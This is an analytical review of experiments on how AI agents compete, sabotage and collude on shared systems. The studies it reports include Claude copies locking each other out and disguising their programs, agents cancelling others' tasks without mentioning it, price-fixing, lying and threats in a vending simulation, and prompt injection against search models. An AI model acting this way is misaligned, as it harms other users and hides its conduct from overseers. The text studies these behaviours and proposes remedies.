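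In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), trained agents learned to farm. In summer they removed a plant that competed with their food crop, and in winter they spread water and the crop's seeds. Agents that gave little weight to future rewards did not learn this, because the work required a large immediate sacrifice and benefited them only later. Similarly, in Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive. Patience can therefore help an agent learn both to improve its surroundings and to attack a rival, since either can mean giving up something now for a later gain.

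### Claiming walls and painting floors

Two other groups of games in Melting Pot let agents mark their surroundings. In Territory, each agent claims walls by painting them its own colour. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a version called Inside Out, in which agents start in a maze and must move towards the centre to claim territory.

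Results from this version are hard to interpret. In one test, even agents trained on that test did no better than agents acting at random. In another, random agents outperformed some of the trained ones. A low score in these tests might reflect difficulty with the game rather than a decision to leave other agents' territory alone.

In Paintball, two teams paint the floor. Players can't walk across the other team's colour, and standing on it lowers their health, so they are more likely to lose a shoot-out. Their own colour raises their health. Painting the floor is therefore an environmental attack to which the painting team is immune. A player standing on the other team's colour can escape by painting over that square, but this takes time, which can be critical during a chase.

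In Capture the Flag, one version of Paintball, agents scored close to random when they faced unfamiliar players. The designers had trained those unfamiliar players with extra points for shooting opponents, because agents that act at random rarely capture a flag and so have little to learn from. Since this training rewarded shooting directly, an aggressive player in Paintball is weaker evidence that competition alone leads to aggression than one in Gathering, where agents had to discover that shooting could help them.

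### When the attacker needs the food too

In most of these games, the attacker keeps what it needs. The beams don't damage apples, hiders don't need ramps, and a team's paint doesn't slow its own players. Externality Mushrooms, another game described by Agapiou and colleagues, is an exception. Five players eat mushrooms of four colours. A red mushroom rewards the player that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points that all five players share. A player that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.1 points, and each red mushroom on the map then has a 25% chance of being destroyed.

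If all the players rely equally on red mushrooms, an attacker that eats an orange one falls behind, because it loses as much food as each rival does, plus the 0.1 points. The attack improves its relative position only if its rivals need red mushrooms more. Suppose each red mushroom is worth 1 point, and the attacker would have eaten one while a rival would have eaten five. The attacker then loses 0.35 points on average and the rival loses 1.25. This would be spite if nothing else changed, but the loss of red mushrooms might also push the rival towards green ones, which benefit everyone. An agent could therefore use the same act to punish selfish players.

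None of the game's four tests includes unfamiliar players that favour orange mushrooms. The collection's main measure is average reward, which doesn't show how often agents chose to destroy the shared food. To detect restraint or spite, researchers would need to count those choices and vary how much the attacker relies on what it destroys.

The rewards also limit what these games can show about rivalry. An agent in Gathering earns nothing for being ahead, so it has no direct reason to accept a loss to hurt its rival. A team in hide-and-seek gains only by beating the other team. Neither game tests the milder rivalry from the two-agent model, in which an agent cares about both its own result and its lead.

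The reward that agents are trained on can matter a lot even when no player can attack the resource, as in the game Clean Up. Seven players pick apples in an orchard that stops producing if a nearby river becomes too polluted. Pollution builds up by itself, and players have to leave the orchard to remove it. In tests by Agapiou and colleagues, only agents trained on the group's average reward did significantly better than random. Agents trained on their own rewards did not, although they all depended on the river. An agent that cleaned would have lost picking time, while the other six shared the benefit.

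Across the whole collection, agents rewarded for the group's success did worse on average than self-interested ones. Agapiou and colleagues point out that an agent has more trouble learning which of its actions helped if its reward also depends on what everyone else does. It may even learn to do nothing, because it gets the same reward when others do the work.

*SocialJax* (2025) is a newer collection of tests of this kind, with games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In *AgentGarten*'s bridge task, by contrast, two cars must exchange places across a bridge wide enough for only one, and they succeed only if both arrive. Either car can block the other, but both arrived in every round, and their time fell from 71 seconds to 41 over four rounds. Neither driver could gain by blocking the bridge, so their cooperation is little evidence of what they would do if only the first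 to cross could win.

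## What do language-model agents do to each other on shared systems?

The agents in those games learned from their scores how to treat rivals. An agent built on a large language model works from written instructions instead, and it brings habits from its earlier training to situations its user may not have foreseen. It can also do much more than the game agents could, because on a shared server it can run any command its account permits, including commands that affect other agents' work.

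### Three instructions for one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which such agents had incompatible instructions. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked on the same application's Python backend, and each copy had instructions to migrate it to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, but the backend ran on a fourth machine that all three used. At the start, none of the copies knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers carried out 120 runs with each model.

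Whenever one agent deployed its version, it displaced another agent's. All the models quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, although each agent was only following its own instruction. In the server example, the owner of firm B's agent also could not tell an attack from a by-product. Among the models, this mistake made the conflict worse, because agents that believed they were under attack began to attack.

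The language-model agents stopped each other's programs, wrote scripts to keep stopping them automatically, and locked each other's accounts out of the machine. Some disguised their programs as another agent's. The lockouts were environmental attacks that worked by blocking access, as Mirai did when it closed login services.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Anthropic classed the rest as unsettled.

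| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force at first and by truce later |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some runs after force |

For Mythos 5, 98% is about 118 of the 120 runs, but the figure describes only how runs ended. In some of them, one agent had already won by locking the others out before it reversed this and agreed to a truce. An owner whose agent was locked out for an hour would still have lost that hour. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not reliably better at settling conflicts, since they can also take forceful action sooner.

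Passivity also has a drawback, because the backend then goes to whichever agent refused to stop. Every run used three copies of the same model, so it is unclear how peaceful a model would remain alongside different ones. A truce requires all three agents to agree, so a single agent that kept attacking would have prevented it.

### When keeping the system usable favours force

One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other two agents' administrative access. It called this very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but it saw the alternative as "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is production, the live system that users rely on). If three agents keep replacing each other's versions, no version runs long enough to be useful.

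The agent treated the shared system as a reason to use force. In the two-agent model, a resource that both sides needed discouraged attacks if an attack destroyed enough of it. Endless redeployment destroys a great deal, but a lockout destroys almost nothing, because the machine keeps running for whoever remains. A state that controls the hub of a payment network is in a similar position. The agents therefore have a reason to end the fighting, because they need a working server, and either a truce or a lockout would end it. We can't tell from one remark in one run how often agents reason this way, or whether such reasoning determines what they do.

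A truce is harder to explain. Suppose an agent values the outcome at 100 if its own language stays in service and at 0 otherwise. Fighting with even a one-in-ten chance of winning is then worth 10, compared with 0 for standing down. Agents that stood down must have given weight to something their instruction did not mention, such as the wider interests of the people they worked for. Consistent with this, agents in many of the runs that ended in truce left messages apologising for what they had done, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

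In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead agreed to a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner got the backend. In one example, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up what their users had asked for.

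The tournament rewarded good work instead of damage, which is what Lazear hoped narrower pay differences would encourage among employees. But it shifted the rivalry to how the work would be measured. If the agents had compared how easily a company's existing staff could maintain each version, a different language might have won. The agents also chose among their three users without consulting them, so the two who lost may not have known there was a contest.

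### Wearing out a system without attacking anyone

Agents can make a shared system almost useless without being hostile. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could accept only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

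An agent can get more places on a shared system by asking for them more often, which is exploitation competition rather than an attack. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second, and each free place goes to whichever agent asks next. Each agent gets about a tenth of the places. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places. When the other nine do the same, each agent's share returns to about a tenth, but the system now has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. If handling requests uses capacity that the jobs need, all ten agents end up worse off.

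Anthropic attributes this kind of failure partly to similarity between agents. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one makes a mistake, the others probably will too. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to each other all defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

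Similarity could in principle help agents avoid conflict. If two agents always make the same choice, either both attack or neither does. Both do better if neither attacks, however little damage an attack causes. The copies in the prisoner's dilemma either did not reason this way or did not act on it.

A language model can also be the shared environment that others compete to influence. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) studied sellers whose products appear on web pages that a search model reads before it makes a recommendation. The researchers planted text on some of these pages to sway the model. This is an environmental attack because it lowers a competitor's chance of a sale by changing what the model reads, without altering the competitor's page.

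Before any attack, Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended both of two invented cameras every time. After an attacker planted text on one camera's page, Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Copilot could not recommend the promoted camera more often than it already did, so the advantage came from recommending the other one less often. Planted text also helped an invented camera compete with established brands, raising its recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, slightly above the 58% for the real cameras.

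Nestaas and colleagues then let up to four competing pages use the method. A seller that had held back could gain by joining in, however many pages were already using it, but all of the sellers did worse than when nobody attacked. One of the search engines used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several planted texts at once. The sellers all depended on the search model making recommendations, but as with the mining pools, this shared dependence gave no single seller a reason to stop.

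Attackers could also hide by planting text on an unrelated page. Such text could promote one news site and suppress the rest, but it succeeded at most 25% of the time with Copilot, compared with 95% or more for text on the product's own page. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page containing the text, so a victim would have had trouble identifying the attacker. The experiments tested search systems from 2024 using invented products on the researchers' own site, and people wrote the planted text. They show a clear incentive to plant such text, but not how often real sellers or their agents do it.

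### Why did agents in another test hardly use sabotage?

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, found that language-model agents rarely attacked when they could, in contrast to the server conflict. Five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, ran for 30 simulated days. They used energy for every token, or word fragment, they generated, and stopped working if they ran out. Each day an agent could try to earn 200, 500 or 800 energy by doing a job, which meant answering an exam question. In one experiment, an agent could also use 10 energy to sabotage a job, so that anyone who did it earned nothing.

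The agents sabotaged only four jobs in all the runs. One model, Qwen3-8B, sabotaged all four, and did so only when instructed to maximise its own energy rather than the group's. Sabotage made up 8% of its choices, so it made only about 50 choices.

Hansen and colleagues point out that sabotage also used up the agent's turn. An agent with an even chance of earning 500 would give up 250 on average, less the energy needed to answer, so the listed figure of 10 greatly understates the sacrifice. Even if sabotage had required no sacrifice, the agent would have gained nothing from it. Successful sabotage was spite, because it stopped a rival from earning without adding to the saboteur's own energy. An agent that followed its instruction would never have chosen sabotage, so the low count is weak evidence of restraint.

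The agents did show some self-interest when it required them to give up less. Before choosing, they recommended actions to one another. In the competitive setting, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals, so that the successful ones would split the reward. Some also asked rivals to give them energy, which they could keep.

| | Server conflict | Energy Society |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Complete a migration that rivals undo | Maximise one's own energy |
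| What an agent gains by stopping a rival | A chance to complete the task | Nothing |
| What an attack uses up | Some working time | 10 energy and the day's turn |
| What agents know about each other | Nothing at first | Energy levels and recent actions |
| Models | Several Claude models | Five small models from other developers |

Any of these differences could explain why the agents fought in one test and not in the other, because neither study changed them one at a time. To separate the effect of the goal from the effect of using a turn on sabotage, researchers could rerun the Energy Society with an instruction to finish ahead of the others, and separately with sabotage that doesn't use up a turn.

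*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best support for the idea that agents disrupt each other because of their goals. The researchers gave an agent a task that needed something another task already held, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. They kept only cases where the new task worked when the resource was free and failed or slowed down when it wasn't. The agent could therefore gain by disrupting the existing task, although nobody had told it to compete. In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. In one of these runs, an agent needed a room for eight people and cancelled a team's regular meeting to get it.

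All 268 cases contained a conflict, so that figure is not an estimate for everyday work. Many also involved direct attacks, such as stopping a program, though in one category the new task could silently overwrite a shared setting, as firm A's agent did. The existing tasks were mostly ordinary programs that could not retaliate, so disrupting them had few consequences for the agent. The results fit an explanation based on the agent's goals, but they fit one based on consequences nearly as well.

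The effect of visibility on sabotage is harder to judge. In the Energy Society, each agent could see what the others had recently done, so a saboteur had reason to expect its rivals would find out. On the server, agents had to work out who was undoing their work, and some used disguises. Laboratory contests with people suggest that fear of retaliation deters some sabotage, but once the server agents discovered one another, some escalated and others made peace. Neither study compared agents that could identify an attacker with agents that couldn't.

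Scarcity might also affect how agents treat each other. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side on a grid, each with 20 units of energy and no way to find more. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take its remaining energy.

| Model | Attack rate | Attack rate when told it was playing a game |
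|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company but behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the choice of model seems to matter. But all the rates in the study are multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six trials per condition. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but adding one sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behavior, so that model may simply be responding to how the prompt describes the situation. The prompt also listed killing other agents among the available actions, and offering that option may have encouraged its use, as giving people a button for burning money may encourage them to press it.

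These were direct attacks that damaged nothing the attacker needed, so they don't show how scarcity affects environmental attack. Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs in one experiment but offered sabotage only in another. An agent short of both energy and jobs might have used sabotage more, or might have been even less willing to lose a turn to it.

Other researchers have started to include rivalry in broader safety tests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated scenarios of "malicious competition", in which a model undermines the agents around it to gain an advantage.

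### Cases outside the laboratory

Confirmed cases from ordinary use are rare. The closest evidence is Anthropic's remark that behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the server test. Anthropic does not say who lost work or how much, so the remark shows that something similar has happened but not how serious it was.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews three prominent incidents. It reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated through unauthorised channels while they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories. In the third incident, a hacking group divided a spying campaign among several Claude agents so that each part looked harmless.

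In all three incidents, the agents worked together against outsiders, so none shows an agent damaging a competitor's environment. Two began as tests, although their effects reached real companies or people. The incidents do show that agents on a shared system may cooperate when their designers expect them to work independently, so a lack of conflict between agents isn't always good for everyone else.

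Anderson says that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain little testing of agents in groups. Apart from some basic tests for Opus 5, the only example is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses. In it, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic had introduced training to make it resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training, and some business-specific training, out of Opus 4.8. This suggests that training explains some of the differences between models, but it doesn't show how agents behave in real businesses. Because there are so few group tests, the lack of sabotage cases in system cards is weak evidence that none occur.

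Sabotage could also go unnoticed. In 31.9% of the cases where an agent in *ClashBench* succeeded at another task's expense, or about one in seven of all runs, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. The owner of the failed task might easily blame a fault in the machine.

### What has worked against it?

The evidence is mixed on whether letting agents talk to each other reduces conflict. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate tasks that affected the same code. Unlike the three migrations, the tasks were compatible if the agents planned for both. For example, one user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it in descending order. A single line of code can do both, but if each agent replaces the line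 with its own version, at least one user won't get the sorting they wanted.

On tasks that required conflicting edits, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that knew both tasks satisfied both users 62% of the time, compared with 16% for two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other. On a second set of tasks, where the two pieces of work only had to fit together, success fell from 86% to 57%. Each agent generally completed its own task, so the loss came from how their work combined.

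Telling an agent that it had a peer made no significant difference. Giving the agents a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss and increased their token use. They usually discussed the right topics, but they read messages late or not at all, and sometimes agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. These agents had no reason to distrust or obstruct each other, so better motives alone would not have fixed the problem.

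Agents did better when they took turns on the same code, succeeding in around half of the cases. But Mediratta and colleagues note that this quickly becomes impractical with more agents, since with 100, each would have to wait for 99 others before starting.

In The Energy Society, agents chose the same job less often when they could recommend actions to each other, but much of this difference may come from having fewer agents left. Without recommendations, these collisions rose from 12.8 to 21 per competitive run. Removing recommendations also saved energy, so more agents stayed active and competed for jobs. In another version, where agents could still make recommendations and all five survived to the end, they collided 19.2 times.

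The agents on the server that reached a truce did so by leaving messages, but Anthropic did not compare runs with and without a way to communicate. Its pricing test shows that communication can also harm outsiders, in this case customers. Between three and eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even with no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

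Separate permissions could prevent the lockouts by removing each agent's power to close other accounts. In the server conflict, Xie and colleagues varied the models, the software that ran them and their instructions, but not their privileges, so this remains untested. The restriction would not stop the agents from overwriting each other's versions, because all three migrations required access to the same backend. Walls, by contrast, could give trained agents separate parts of an orchard.

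When work can be divided, having agents work separately reduces collaboration as well as conflict. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game in a shared code repository. Groups of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files, but they hardly collaborated. Older models worked on the same files and left many of their changes unfinished. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

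A quota is the natural remedy for the flooded job queue. In the calculation with ten agents, limiting each to one request per second would cut the traffic from 300 requests to 10, and each agent would still get a tenth of the places. The test did not include a quota, so its real effect is unknown, and agents that can create new accounts might get around it.

Charging agents for use might not be enough to limit it. In the Energy Society, the largest model was normally charged three times as much energy per token as in a version where all the models were charged the same rate. In the competitive setting, it spent an average of 451 energy per round at the higher rate and 153 at the lower one. Both figures work out at about 10,000 tokens per round, so tripling the rate barely changed how much the model generated, even though it usually ran out of energy after about five rounds. A hard limit would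 not depend on the agent choosing to use less.

Xie and colleagues found that telling agents not to affect existing tasks made them disrupt those tasks less often, but did not eliminate the disruption. Agents given this instruction had to find another way to do their own jobs, and sometimes there was none. Telling agents that they could stop local processes made disruption more common.

Referring the conflict to a human would deal with that problem. Xie and colleagues describe the ideal agent as one that tries to work around the existing task and, if it can't, explains the conflict and lets the user decide. Many of the server agents eventually asked for a human, but usually after the damage, and the researchers did not test whether asking earlier would have prevented it. A user who wants the meeting room has a reason to approve cancelling someone else's meeting, so the decision has to go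 to a person responsible for both meetings.
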